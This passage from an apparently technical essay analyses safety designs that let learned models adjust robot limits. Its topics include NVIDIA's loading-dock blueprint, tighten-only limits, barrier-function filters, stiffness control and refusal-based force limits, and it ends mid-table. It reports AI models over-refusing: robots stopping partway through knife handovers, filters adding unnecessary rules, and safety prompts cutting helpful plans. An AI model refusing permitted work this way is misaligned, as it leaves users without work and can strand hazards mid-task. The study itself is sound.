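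NVIDIA provides these ranges to help interpret test results, not as acceptance criteria or measured performance, so they don't show how often a real installation would fail. They still indicate how far the testing is from a safety rating. The full set of scenarios lasts 45 minutes, whereas demonstrating PL d by testing alone would take millions of hours.

### Clear images, late reports and silence

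The image monitor wouldn't help if the detector confidently missed a person. If a worker crouches beside a pallet in good light, the image has normal brightness and sharpness, so the monitor reports a healthy camera even if the detector finds nobody. NVIDIA doesn't list a check for missed detections among the monitor's functions.

The response to a degraded camera also appears weaker than NVIDIA's launch post suggests. According to the post, the decision logic reactivates the robot's onboard protection when the monitor flags a problem. But the detailed documentation lists a safe state only when all safety-relevant cameras are invalid. If one camera fogs up, the decision logic discards that camera's events and continues with the others. If only that camera covered one corner of the restricted area, someone could walk in there while the truck's protection stays muted. An integrator could fix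 this by requiring every camera that covers the dock to be healthy before the software may mute the protection.

Discarding stale events creates a similar problem. It makes sense to ignore an old report of a person's position, but a report that someone entered the trailer remains true until that person leaves. If the network delays an entry report by 1.1 seconds and the software discards it, the count is wrong from then on. A late entry report should trigger "unmute" and a check of the trailer.

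The event feed can also fail without raising an alarm. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* explains that the software silently drops malformed messages and only logs errors in receiving them, so a fault may look the same as an empty dock, which also produces no events. The software checks that the perception services are running, but a running service can still send malformed messages.

Another monitor, which checks the perception software, is still a preview feature. If it finds a fault, the reference logic ignores new events when making decisions instead of commanding a safe state, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. If a truck's safety functions were muted at that moment, they could therefore stay muted while someone walks in. NVIDIA says this behaviour is not validated for safety use and lets users leave the monitor out.

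### Heartbeats and the latched safe state

The blueprint handles broken connections more cautiously. A gateway passes events to the decision logic and sends it a "heartbeat" message every two seconds. After a set number of missed heartbeats, the decision logic enters a safe state, in which it repeatedly sends "unmute" and an error command. Missing or out-of-sequence messages and faults in the fusion software also trigger the safe state. The safe state latches, so it continues after the fault has cleared.

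Leaving it takes a handshake:

1. An operator types "release" at the command receiver, the program that takes commands on the truck's side.
2. The decision logic checks whether any fault is still active.
3. If one is, it refuses and repeats the safe commands.
4. If none is, it accepts, sends "unmute" once more, clears the latch and resets its internal state.

The latch, which NVIDIA added in version 1.3, resembles the manual reset in conventional muting. But it can take a long time to engage, because each part of the system tolerates several missed heartbeats.

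| Connection | Missed heartbeats allowed | Time until a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway to decision logic | 10 | about 20 s |
| Decision logic to command receiver, by default | 10 | about 55 s |
| Event feed to fusion software, as shipped | 50 | about 250 s |
| Decision logic to command receiver, in NVIDIA's sample commands | 100 | about 9 minutes |

NVIDIA states the limit of 10 for the gateway in the guide's other example, which monitors the distance between a person and a humanoid. In 20 seconds, a truck at 1.5 m/s can travel 30 m. Other checks may react sooner, and NVIDIA says to use the nine-minute setting only for demonstrations. But a heartbeat that takes seconds to fail is far too slow to protect a person beside a moving truck.

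A permission that expires would be safer. For example, the truck could restore its protection unless it receives a fresh "mute" command every fifth of a second. A cut cable would then end the muting almost at once. An expiring permission wouldn't correct a wrong count, because the software would keep renewing it.

The release step is also weak because the decision logic checks only its own faults and has no information about who is in the trailer. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to confirm first that the truck and all people are out of the trailer and the restricted area. If an operator at a distant console overlooks someone in the trailer, the reset presumably sets the count to zero, and the truck can mute its protection the next time it drives in.

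The release doesn't always need an operator. When the command receiver restarts, it automatically sends one release request, which the decision logic accepts if the fault has cleared. A power cut at the receiver could therefore end the safe state without anyone looking into the trailer. Integrators could remove the automatic request and put the release button where the operator can see the whole trailer.

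### Where a rated sensor could help

NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* says that the blueprint's decision logic may take in signals from additional sensors, which allows stronger protection. A certified light curtain across the trailer entrance could cover the case in the table above. Once the truck is fully inside, nothing else should cross the entrance, so any interruption of the curtain could restore the truck's protection and keep it on until someone has checked the trailer.

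The curtain wouldn't detect someone who was already inside when the truck arrived. A worker could check the trailer and press a button before the first trip, and the curtain could cancel that confirmation if anyone entered afterwards. The system would have to allow for the truck's own trips through the curtain, but conventional muting methods can already handle this. The cameras could then add restrictions, such as stopping the truck as someone approaches the dock. This would preserve most of the time savings inside the trailer but require a short inspection of each trailer.

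Even with such additions, the published example suits only a dock with one forklift. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* warns that if several forklifts enter the same area, the software may not reliably match its commands to the right one. A "mute" command meant for the forklift in the trailer could then reach one that is driving among people.

### What TÜV Rheinland inspected

NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* calls the trailer-loading example a "safety concept, successfully inspected by TÜV Rheinland", the German testing company. A safety concept normally sets out the hazards, the safety functions that should control them and the planned design. An inspection at this stage can show that the plan is sound, but not how often the detector misses a person, what performance level any forklift achieves or whether the cameras at a particular dock cover every approach.

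In NVIDIA's certification process, those steps come later. A manufacturer first has NVIDIA's inspection lab check how it has built the Halos components into its product. It then takes the lab's certificate to an independent body, such as TÜV Rheinland, for final certification of the complete system. The safety island is designed for functions up to SIL 3, a high reliability grade, but that grade applies to the hardware and how its makers developed it, not to the accuracy of the people count. Version 1.3 of the blueprint is an early-access release, and NVIDIA says some of its features should not go into production.

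From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, will replace the Machinery Directive. It requires an independent notified body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", so a self-declaration will not be enough for these components, even if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards. The same applies to such systems when they are built into a machine and perform a safety function. The rule would clearly cover a person detector that keeps learning on site. Whether it covers a detector whose training ended before sale is less clear, since "self-evolving" could mean only systems that continue to change. A manufacturer that wants to use a fixed model to mute a forklift's protection should ask a notified body whether the rule applies before designing the rest of the system around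 that model.

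## Letting the learned model only tighten limits

At the loading dock, a model that fails to detect one person could switch off a forklift's protection. Under tighten-only authority, the same error leaves the certified protection unchanged, because the model can add restrictions but can't remove any. An engineer can prove this guarantee without knowing how often the model is wrong. But the guarantee is narrower than it first appears, and a tighter limit can sometimes hurt someone.

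### The minimum rule

Let L_c be the certified limit on some quantity, such as speed, and L_m the limit that the learned model requests. The robot then obeys

L = min(L_c, L_m).

A minimum is never larger than either of its inputs, so L can't exceed L_c whatever the model outputs. The table shows this for a certified limit of 0.5 m/s.

| What happens | Model's request | Limit applied |
|---|---|---|
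| The model detects a cook nearby | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| The model misses the cook | 2 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| The model crashes | None | 0.5 m/s |
| The model mistakes a coat for a cook | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

For a separation distance, the larger value is the stricter one, so the rule takes the maximum instead.

The certified chain also keeps its performance level. No fault in the model can stop the chain from enforcing 0.5 m/s, so the model's failure rate isn't added to the chain's.

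On a real robot, the proof depends on the certified controller measuring the arm's actual speed and cutting the power itself. If one program runs the model and also enforces the limit, a single crash could disable both.

The model must also have no way to change L_c, even indirectly, such as by resetting the safety controller or choosing the tool setting. If a model can switch the tool setting from "knife" to "sponge", it may be able to raise every limit at once, even if it can only lower the speed limit directly.

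How the code compares the two limits matters, because a software fault can turn the model's request into "not a number", a special value for which every "smaller than" test is false. Code that uses the certified limit only when it is smaller than the model's request will then pass the invalid value to the robot. The certified limit stays in force if the code instead uses the model's request only when that request is smaller than the certified limit.

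Finally, tightening a limit makes the robot safer only if a lower value is safer. This is usually true of speed, but it is less clear for a setting such as stiffness, and even stopping can injure someone if it happens at the wrong moment.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. They wanted to run new, complex control software without verifying all of it. The complex controller runs the machine while a simple, verified controller stands by. At every step, a decision module checks whether the machine is about to leave the states from which the simple controller can recover, and if so, switches to that controller. Sha has cited the Boeing 777 as a similar design, since its backup flight controller uses the proven control laws of the older 747.

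The switch has to come early enough for the arm to stop before the boundary. Suppose an arm moves towards the boundary at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and brakes at 5 m/s². It travels 10 cm before it starts braking and another 10 cm while braking, so the module must act at least 20 cm before the boundary.

The verified part also needs trustworthy inputs. An arm can measure its own position with safety-rated joint sensors, so a fixed boundary suits this design well. If the boundary moves with a person and only a learned camera system locates that person, the arm may hit them even when the simple controller follows its rules.

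### Slowing down before the boundary

A control barrier function does the same job gradually. It is a number h that measures how much safety margin is left, such as the distance between a knife and a forbidden area. The robot is safe while h is zero or more. In its simplest form, the rule is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is how fast the margin changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. With α = 2 per second, a knife 50 cm from the boundary may approach at up to 1 m/s. At 10 cm it may approach at only 20 cm/s, and at the boundary it may not approach at all.

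A safety filter applies this rule to commands from a person or a learned controller. Many times a second, it calculates which motion satisfying the inequality is closest to the command. Adding an inequality can only remove motions from the permitted set, so a learned model that only adds inequalities can only tighten the limits. But the proof covers only the hazards that someone has turned into an h, so the filter has no inequality for a hazard the model overlooks.

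### Filters that use common sense

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, used a language model to write such inequalities for a robot arm. The system first builds a 3D map of the scene from 50 to 200 depth images and labels the objects. It then asks the language model, GPT-4o, about each object, for example whether a cup of water could cause damage if the arm carried it above the laptop. The system uses the answers to add forbidden regions, slow the arm's approach to some objects, and discourage tilting the cup.

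A person steered the arm through 40 trajectories with each method. An ordinary collision filter doesn't stop the arm from carrying water above books, and with that filter the arm broke the common-sense rules in 65% of time steps in that task and 31% in a task with a knife near balloons. With the new filter, the arm broke no rules in any task. In a separate test, people using the new filter moved 132 bottles an hour, compared with 120 for people without it.

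The zero shows that the filter enforces the rules it receives. Brunke and colleagues also tested whether the language model lists the right rules, using more than 50 known constraints. The model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. At those rates, a scene with 50 real constraints would get about 82 restrictions, 33 of them unnecessary. The 99% is probably optimistic, because the team adjusted the prompt until the results on its validation set were good enough. All the scenes were static, so the experiments don't show how the filter would respond to a cook walking in.

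The design only adds constraints. If the language model lists nothing, the arm must still avoid hitting itself or mapped objects and stay within its joint limits. The tilt rule is weaker than the others because it is a penalty that the filter weighs against following the command, so the filter can still tilt the cup.

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) put a similar filter behind a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motion. Their system, AEGIS, uses a second model to identify the single obstacle most likely to get in the way. AEGIS then locates that obstacle, encloses it in an ellipsoid and keeps the robot's gripper outside. If the planned motion is already safe, the filter does not change it.

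Across 1,600 simulated episodes, the share without a collision rose from 17% to 69% when the robot could both move and turn its gripper. Task success rose from 58% to 68%, partly because the robot no longer knocked objects into its way. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions in the remaining 31% of episodes mainly to perception errors, such as choosing the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size. The filter protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

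AEGIS adds a constraint, but it can steer the robot into situations that its main model hasn't learned to handle. When the arm rose higher than usual to avoid an obstacle, the main model sometimes behaved erratically and failed to finish the task. On the longest tasks, success fell from 54% to 46%. A certified limit beneath AEGIS would have to work for motions that the main model would never have produced on its own.

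*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes the third system, CORE, which is built for mobile robots in unfamiliar buildings. For each scene, a vision-language model lists safe regions, such as the floor, and unsafe regions, such as the area around a wet-floor sign or between traffic cones. The robot may enter only the parts of safe regions that don't overlap unsafe ones.

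In simulation, the team deliberately steered the robot towards hazards of this kind. CORE prevented 93% of the violations, while a filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none. On a real four-legged robot, CORE prevented 13 of 15 violations. In one simulated hospital run, the model recognised a bin and a table but missed the wet-floor sign. In other failures, it recognised the hazard too late.

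CORE does more than tighten limits, because the robot may enter any region the model lists as safe. If the model labels a wet patch as ordinary floor, the robot may drive onto it. The map can also be slow to close off an area. It counts "safe" and "unsafe" observations for each small square of floor and keeps a square open until the unsafe ones outnumber the safe ones, so a square with 200 safe observations needs 201 unsafe ones before it closes.

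New information takes about five seconds to pass through the system, and a robot moving at 1 m/s travels five metres in that time. The system also discards measurements closer than 3 m, because nearby objects block the camera's view of the wider scene. It would therefore be poor at detecting a person who steps out beside the robot. Ravichandran and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of trips will be safe if their estimate of the model's detection rate is right. That level of safety is useful for an extra layer above a certified scanner, but far too low for the only protection.

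| System | What the model contributes | Does it only add constraints? | What remains if the model misses a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues | Forbidden regions, slower approaches, less tilting | Yes | Collision avoidance and joint limits |
| Hu and colleagues | One obstacle to avoid | Yes, but it can redirect the arm | The main model's own motion |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Safe and unsafe regions | No | Permission to enter, if the model has labelled the area safe |

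None of the three enforces its constraints with a safety-rated controller. They show what a learned layer could add to a certified system, but they don't supply the certified limit that the minimum rule needs.

### Old answers

A vision-language model may take half a second or more to answer, and the scene can change in the meantime. One remedy is to widen the safety margin as the latest answer gets older. Suppose the filter keeps a knife 5 cm from an object and 50 cm from a person. When the model reports "object", the filter assumes a 10% chance that the report is wrong. As the answer ages, the filter moves that probability towards certainty that a person is there:

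p = 1 − 0.9e^(−t),

where t is the age of the image in seconds. It then sets the margin to 5 cm plus p times 45 cm.

| Age of the image | Assumed chance of a person | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10% | 10 cm |
| 0.5 s | 45% | 25 cm |
| 1 s | 67% | 35 cm |
| 3 s | 96% | 48 cm |

The clock that measures the evidence's age has to start when the camera takes the image. If it starts when the model's answer arrives, a model that takes half a second gets a 10 cm margin when it should get 25 cm. As the evidence ages, the estimated probability that a person is present should also drift towards 100%. If it drifts towards 60%, say, the margin around a confirmed person shrinks, which relaxes the limit without any new information.

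If the certified margin is 5 cm, the model in this design can only tighten the limit, because it only adds distance. But every fresh "object" answer relaxes the limit if the certified margin is 50 cm.

### How Google DeepMind layers its safeguards

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini Robotics models, also adds learned safeguards to conventional ones. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but together help prevent accidents. The models should stop work when a person enters the robot's area, but Google DeepMind warns that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system" and makes users responsible for operating the models and their equipment safely.

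That warning appears in a description of Gemini Robotics 1.5. Its successor combines traditional physical safety measures with AI safety frameworks, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can detect people nearby and call a safety function that stops the robot. Its model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports significant gains in monitoring human safety. Parada calls stopping for people a key requirement of collaborative safety standards, which also require evidence of how reliably the robot stops.

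A model that can only request a stop can tighten a robot's limits but not relax them. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* explains that developers can declare low-level control interfaces for the model to use. If one of those interfaces raises the speed limit or restarts the robot after a stop, ER 2 can also loosen protection.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) is more optimistic about certification. It tests AI models on physical safety with the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmarks and finds that the models perform differently on text than on images and video. Smaller models and those with less computing time typically do worse, which is a drawback for a safeguard that has to act quickly. The paper argues that closing such gaps will enable AI systems to meet standards such as ISO 13849-1. I think better scores are necessary but not sufficient, because the benchmarks don't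 measure the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

### When the certified limit is too loose

The most serious objection to tighten-only authority is that an engineer can satisfy it by certifying a loose limit. Suppose an arm needs to move at 1.5 m/s to be useful. The engineer certifies a limit of 1.5 m/s at PL d and lets a model lower it to 0.25 m/s when someone comes near. The model can only tighten the limit, and the certified controller will reliably stop the arm from exceeding 1.5 m/s. But if the model fails to lower the limit, the arm can still hit someone at 1.4 m/s.

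If people approach the arm three times an hour and the model misses one person in 1,000, the arm fails to slow down for someone about once every 330 hours, far more often than PL d allows. The certificate is still valid, but the limit it covers doesn't protect the person, whose safety depends on the model.

An engineer could instead certify 0.25 m/s as the default and let the model raise it to 1.5 m/s when the area is clear. The two robots behave differently only when the model's output is wrong or late.

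| What happens as a cook walks in | Loose default, model tightens | Tight default, model relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| The model detects the cook in time | 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| The model has crashed | 1.5 m/s until someone notices | 0.25 m/s once the last permission expires |
| The model answers a second late | 1.5 m/s for that second | 1.5 m/s until the permission expires or the answer arrives |
| The model wrongly reports "clear" | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

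The tight default is better when the model gives no answer. It also helps with late answers if each permission expires a fixed time after the camera took the image. If that time is counted from when the answer arrives, a slow model can keep renewing the permission with old images. Neither default helps when the model wrongly reports with high confidence that the area is clear. Misleading content in a scene can also cause a wrong answer, and either design would act on it.

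With the loose default, a safety-rated timer can give the same protection against lost model output by lowering the limit to 0.25 m/s whenever fresh output stops arriving. The two designs are then practically the same. Readers therefore learn little about a robot's safety from the term "tighten-only" unless the description also gives the certified limit and what happens when the model stops producing output.

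The rule works well where the certified limit is tolerable by itself. For example, if the arm moves a soft sponge at 0.5 m/s in a workspace that keeps heads out of its path, and the model misses a hand, the contact should stay within the limits for a brief impact. The rule is not enough for a knife, because any force limit that allows cutting also allows a serious injury. A certified boundary around the chopping board or a rated presence sensor has to protect the hand, and the model can then add to that protection.

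A loose default also makes unnecessary restrictions more dangerous. If a language model adds 33 pointless rules to a scene, the staff may switch the model off. Doing so removes only an extra precaution if the certified limit is tolerable on its own, but it removes the main protection if that limit is loose.

### When tightening hurts

Stopping can cause an injury or prolong one, but the minimum rule treats a limit of zero as the safest value. Suppose an arm is carrying a pan of hot oil at 0.5 m/s when a model detects a cook and requests a stop. Braking at 5 m/s² would spill oil from the 24 cm pan described earlier, whereas braking at 2 m/s² would keep the oil in and add less than 4 cm to the stopping distance. Once stopped, the arm would be holding hot oil beside the cook, possibly blocking the only way out.

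The robot could respond more gently by slowing down and putting the pan on a heatproof surface that the designer chose in advance. It would still be moving near a person, so the certified limits would still have to apply. A model that only requests lower speeds can't produce this response, because the robot also needs a safe place to go.

Clamping is a clearer case. When a 4 kg arm traps a hand against a counter at 0.25 m/s, the spring model used earlier gives a compression of 1.8 mm at the peak force. Backing off by 2 mm would release the hand, but a speed limit of zero prevents this. If the brakes lock at the peak, the robot keeps pressing on the hand. A certified controller could allow a slow retreat of about a centimetre along the path the arm has just taken, provided the retreat can't trap something on the other side.

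Adding a constraint can also force a robot to move. If a late answer extends a forbidden area over the robot's current position, the margin h becomes negative. The right-hand side of the barrier inequality is then positive, so the margin has to grow and standing still violates the inequality. The filter will command the robot to move out, perhaps towards someone the model hasn't detected. Ravichandran and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an update never makes the robot's current position unsafe. With a delay of about five seconds, I doubt this assumption always holds around moving people.

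Too much caution can also leave the work undone. *LEASH* (2026) tested four recent AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on a real robot with people nearby. The tasks included moving a cleaver around a hand and handing someone a small knife, and none of the models completed either one safely. In many trials the robot never began the required movement, and in two of the cleaver trials the arm lifted before the model declined to continue. If a model refuses partway through, someone has to deal with whatever position the robot has reached, whereas refusing before the robot picks up a blade only wastes time.

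Designers therefore need to decide in advance how each task may end. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that teams must define approved exit states for when an industrial robot loses its authorisation to act. For a kitchen robot, the exit state might be an empty gripper, a knife in its holder or a pan on a trivet. An assessor could test these by triggering a stop at each stage of the task, with water in the pan instead of oil.

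## Letting the model choose force and stiffness inside a fixed outer bound

A speed limit isn't enough for a robot that has to press on things. It needs to push firmly to scrub a pan but give way when handing someone a glass. Several recent systems let a learned model choose how hard and how stiffly the arm pushes, while a fixed rule bounds what the arm can do. How well that rule protects people depends on which physical quantity it limits.

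### An arm that behaves like a spring

Impedance control makes an arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected its gripper to a target point. In one direction, with the target at rest, the force is

F = K(x_target − x) − Dv,

where K is the stiffness, x the gripper's position, D the damping and v the gripper's velocity. If K is 500 N/m and an obstacle holds the gripper 2 cm short of its target, the arm pushes with 500 × 0.02 = 10 N. At 2,000 N/m, it pushes with 40 N.

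To press on a pan, the controller places the target below the pan's surface. The arm can't reach the target, so the spring stays stretched and supplies the push. A hand caught under the sponge keeps the arm even farther from the target, so the force rises. The table compares three ways of producing the 80 N push from the earlier scrubbing example. The figures are based on a hand 3 cm thick that doesn't compress, and a 5 kg arm that converts all the spring's energy into kinetic energy if the sponge slips off the rim.

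| Stiffness | Target below the surface | Force on the pan | Force on a trapped hand | Stored energy | Speed after a slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 N/m | 16 cm | 80 N | 95 N | 6.4 J | 1.6 m/s |
| 2,000 N/m | 4 cm | 80 N | 140 N | 1.6 J | 0.8 m/s |
| 4,000 N/m | 2 cm | 80 N | 200 N | 0.8 J | 0.6 m/s |

The stiffest setting exceeds the 140 N limit for a trapped hand. The softest stays well within it but stores eight times as much energy, so the arm would move forward much faster after a slip (damping would reduce all three speeds). The outer bound therefore has to cap total force and speed as well as stiffness, because a model could combine a soft spring with a very distant target.

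Softening the arm after contact helps too. In *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), the contact force fell faster when the controller switched to a lower stiffness. The robot ended every collision and clamping contact within 130 milliseconds.

Choosing stiffness well also makes the robot better at its job. *CompVLA* (Kim, Ha et al., 2026) trains a vision-language-action model to predict both the stiffness and how far to shift the target. In the training data, stiffness along the direction of contact falls from 500 to 200 N/m as the force rises from 1 to 15 N. It stays at 500 N/m in the other directions, so an arm wiping a whiteboard can yield as it presses against the board and still follow its path across it.

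This model erased 92.9% of the letters on a whiteboard. A standard model with stiffness fixed at the maximum erased 17.8%, and in one typical failure it pressed so hard that the arm's built-in safety stop ended the trial. In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues removed the target shift but kept the predicted stiffness, and erasing fell from 96% to 7% because the arm no longer pressed hard enough. A model therefore needs some control over force to do contact work well, but force can also hurt someone.

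### Picking from a list of tested settings

Mahmoud, Sam and colleagues (2025), in *SafeHumanoid*, restrict the model to settings that people have already tried. Their system controls the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid in four steps:

1. A camera in the robot's head sends one or two images a second to a separate computer.
2. A vision-language model fills in a fixed form, with entries such as the task, the main object, whether it is fragile and whether a person is present.
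3. Software converts the form into a list of 384 numbers and finds the most similar of 16 stored scenarios.
4. That scenario supplies a stiffness and a damping value for each of 14 arm joints, plus a speed.

The robot uses the latest valid settings until new ones arrive. It switches to a conservative profile if the connection fails, no scenario matches well, or two match almost equally well.

The team built the list from trials on the robot, discarding settings that caused excessive force and comparing the rest with ISO/TS 15066. They then ran six tabletop experiments, including wiping, picking up a cube and pouring soy sauce. The system changed its settings as intended in all six, typically lowering the stiffness, raising the damping and slowing down when a hand came into view. It also chose a soft setting for handing over a pin, which was not in the list.

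Success here meant that the settings changed in the right direction. Mahmoud and colleagues report no contact forces from these experiments, so the results show that the system can respond to a visible hand, but not how hard the arm would have pressed on it. The response took up to 1.4 s, which they call unsatisfactory for fast-changing interaction. In that time, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 2.2 m and could reach the arm before it softens.

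A list is easier to test than free numerical output. An assessor can test all 16 settings and the 240 possible switches between them, whereas a model that outputs numbers can produce combinations that nobody has tried. The worst the model can do with a list is pick the wrong entry, but that can still be a wrong relaxation. If the model enters "no person" on the form while a hand is on the counter, the form may match an empty scene perfectly, in which case the conservative profile won't take over. The list then protects the hand only if its stiffest and fastest entry is tolerable with a hand in the way.

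The arm's posture also matters, because the stored values apply to joints. For a single joint, the stiffness at the gripper is the joint stiffness divided by the square of the distance from the joint to the gripper. A joint with 60 N·m per radian gives 240 N/m at 50 cm but 960 N/m at 25 cm. With the same approved setting, the arm can therefore push four times as hard when folded, so the assessor would have to test the setting in that posture too.

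### Letting the model output the numbers

*CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to choose stiffness and damping values about once a second. The model receives camera images, the task and force readings. It first classifies the arm as moving freely, approaching, in contact or withdrawing, and then outputs values for three directions. A separate rule runs 1,000 times a second and multiplies the stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1 when the measured force is too high. If the model outputs a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and the arm is 4 cm short of its target, the lowest factor reduces the force from 40 N to 8 N.

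The team added this system to three existing robot models and tested them on eight simulated tasks, such as inserting a peg and opening a drawer. A trial counted as a failure if the force exceeded 30 N three times in a row. Average success rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, and seven of the eight tasks improved, but most trials still failed. Zhang and colleagues describe fewer force violations but don't give counts. On a real arm, the system used a stiffness of 400 to 600 for wiping a whiteboard and 800 to 1,000 for pushing a 3 kg box.

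The fast rule is weaker than an outer bound because it scales the model's chosen stiffness instead of capping the force. If the model chose 10,000 N/m, the lowest factor would reduce it to 2,000 N/m, which gives 80 N at 4 cm of displacement. The prompt specifies the model's range, but a certified controller would have to enforce it.

*PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) puts more rules between the model and the arm. The model proposes the target object, the stage of the task, and values for stiffness, damping and virtual mass (how heavy the arm should feel). A program checks each proposal 250 times a second. It clips the stiffness to between 0 and 2,000 N/m and limits the other values in a similar way. If a proposal is more than 0.3 s old, the program softens the arm and pauses the task. A force monitor slows the arm to 40% of its speed when the sideways force reaches 15 N and stops it at 25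 N.

The program also keeps the arm passive, meaning it can't release more energy than it has received or stored. Raising the stiffness of an already stretched spring adds energy. For example, going from 500 to 2,000 N/m at a stretch of 2 cm adds ½ × 1,500 × 0.02² = 0.3 J. The program subtracts this energy from an "energy tank", a running total that grows as damping absorbs energy. If the total is too low, the program makes only part of the change.

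With the checks in place, none of 1,000 deliberately bad proposals broke the passivity rule, compared with 50.5% without them. But Cao and colleagues point out that passivity doesn't limit peak force. The energy tank keeps the controller stable, but its limit is far too high to prevent injury. It starts with 10 J and can hold 20 J, assuming standard units, whereas a right-angled edge can break skin at less than 1 J.

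In simulation, 79.2% of 144 trials stayed within the force, torque and passivity limits when the model's proposals were random, compared with 100% when the model had live images and instructions. Since the passivity rule holds for any proposal, the other trials presumably exceeded a force or torque limit. The force therefore still depended on the quality of the model's proposals, which an outer bound is supposed to prevent. A monitor that reacts once the force has reached 25 N can't stop a hard impact from exceeding that level.

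Results on a real arm were better. PaCo-VLA inserted a connector in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 18 for a controller with only an energy tank and 11 for one with the checks but no language or vision. Forces stayed below the warning threshold in all 90 trials. PaCo-VLA also plugged in an electric car's charging gun in 17 of 30 attempts, while π0.5, a model that commands motion directly, succeeded in 4. These tasks need little force, however, and the same 25 N stop would halt a robot scrubbing at 80 N.

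### Limiting impact energy by body part

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes SARA shield, a system that limits the arm's kinetic energy instead. It can sit beneath any planner, including a learned one. About 167 times a second, it plans the next short movement followed by a complete stop. It then calculates everywhere the arm could be during that time, and everywhere each part of the person's body could reach at up to 1.6 m/s.

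If the two areas overlap, contact is possible, and the arm's energy must be below the limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact. If the plan fails this check, the robot carries out the last stopping motion that passed. The table gives some of the limits, with the corresponding speed of a 4 kg arm in brackets. The wedge, edge and sheet are similar to the shapes in the pendulum tests described earlier.

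| Contact | Blunt | Wedge | Edge | Sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped hand | 0.49 J (0.49 m/s) | 0.05 J (0.16 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) |
| Free hand | 0.49 J (0.49 m/s) | 2.0 J (1.0 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.43 m/s) | 0.9 J (0.67 m/s) |
| Trapped face | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) | 0.05 J (0.16 m/s) | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) |

The limits allow a wedge to hit a free hand with four times the energy of a blunt tool, which looks wrong. The blunt limits come from the ISO standard, which aims to prevent pain, while the limits for sharp shapes on a free hand come from experiments on skin injury. A cautious designer would use the lower of the two.

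SARA shield applies the limits for a trapped body part unless it can rule out trapping. It rules out trapping when the gap between a section of the arm and the nearest fixed surface is wider than the body part, or when every point on that section is moving away from the surface. It also checks whether two sections of the arm could pinch someone, and whether the arm could trap both hands at once. To rule out trapping, it needs a map of the counters and walls.

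To measure how much the limits slow the robot, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary robot. They then simulated the robot's movements around the recorded people. The percentages below are for a blunt tool.

| Method | Share of the unrestricted movement completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
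| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last moment that still prevents contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, assuming any contact could trap someone | 82.3% |
| SARA shield with trapping detection | 92.6% |

With sharp tools, the full system still completed 92.5%, because most possible contacts were free. On a real robot, it completed 93.7%, compared with 55.9% for stopping at the last moment.

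The team also drove the arm into a force-measuring device, with four tool shapes and settings for five body parts, and no reading exceeded its limit. They entered the body part's position by hand, so these tests checked how well the robot slows down but not how well it detects people. In the experiments with people, a motion-capture system tracked them. If a learned camera system tracked people in a kitchen instead and missed someone, SARA shield would find no possible contact and allow full speed. The energy limits are therefore an outer bound only if they always apply, which would lose some of the time saved.

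The guarantee also covers only the initial impact. A separate force sensor had to detect the contact and limit any sustained squeezing, which took up to 100 milliseconds. Like most such methods, SARA shield assumes that people don't move into the robot and hurt themselves.

### Relying on the model to refuse

A model could also limit force by refusing dangerous requests. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (Xie, Rice and Correll, 2025) tested this with three models from early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 Mini. Each model was given an image and had to plan the forces and torques for a task. Three tasks were harmful (breaking a wrist, stabbing a man and strangling a neck) and three were helpful (setting a dislocated wrist, making a surgical incision and massaging a neck).

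In half of the 1,800 queries, the prompt also included Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids robots from injuring humans, and an instruction to stop if the model might break that law. In a second experiment, 360 queries asked for grip forces on a wrist or neck.

| Share of queries that produced a forceful plan | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, pushing and twisting | 53% | 19% |
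| Helpful, pushing and twisting | 50% | 38–39% |
| Harmful, gripping | 67% | 1.7% |
| Helpful, gripping | 91% | 45% |

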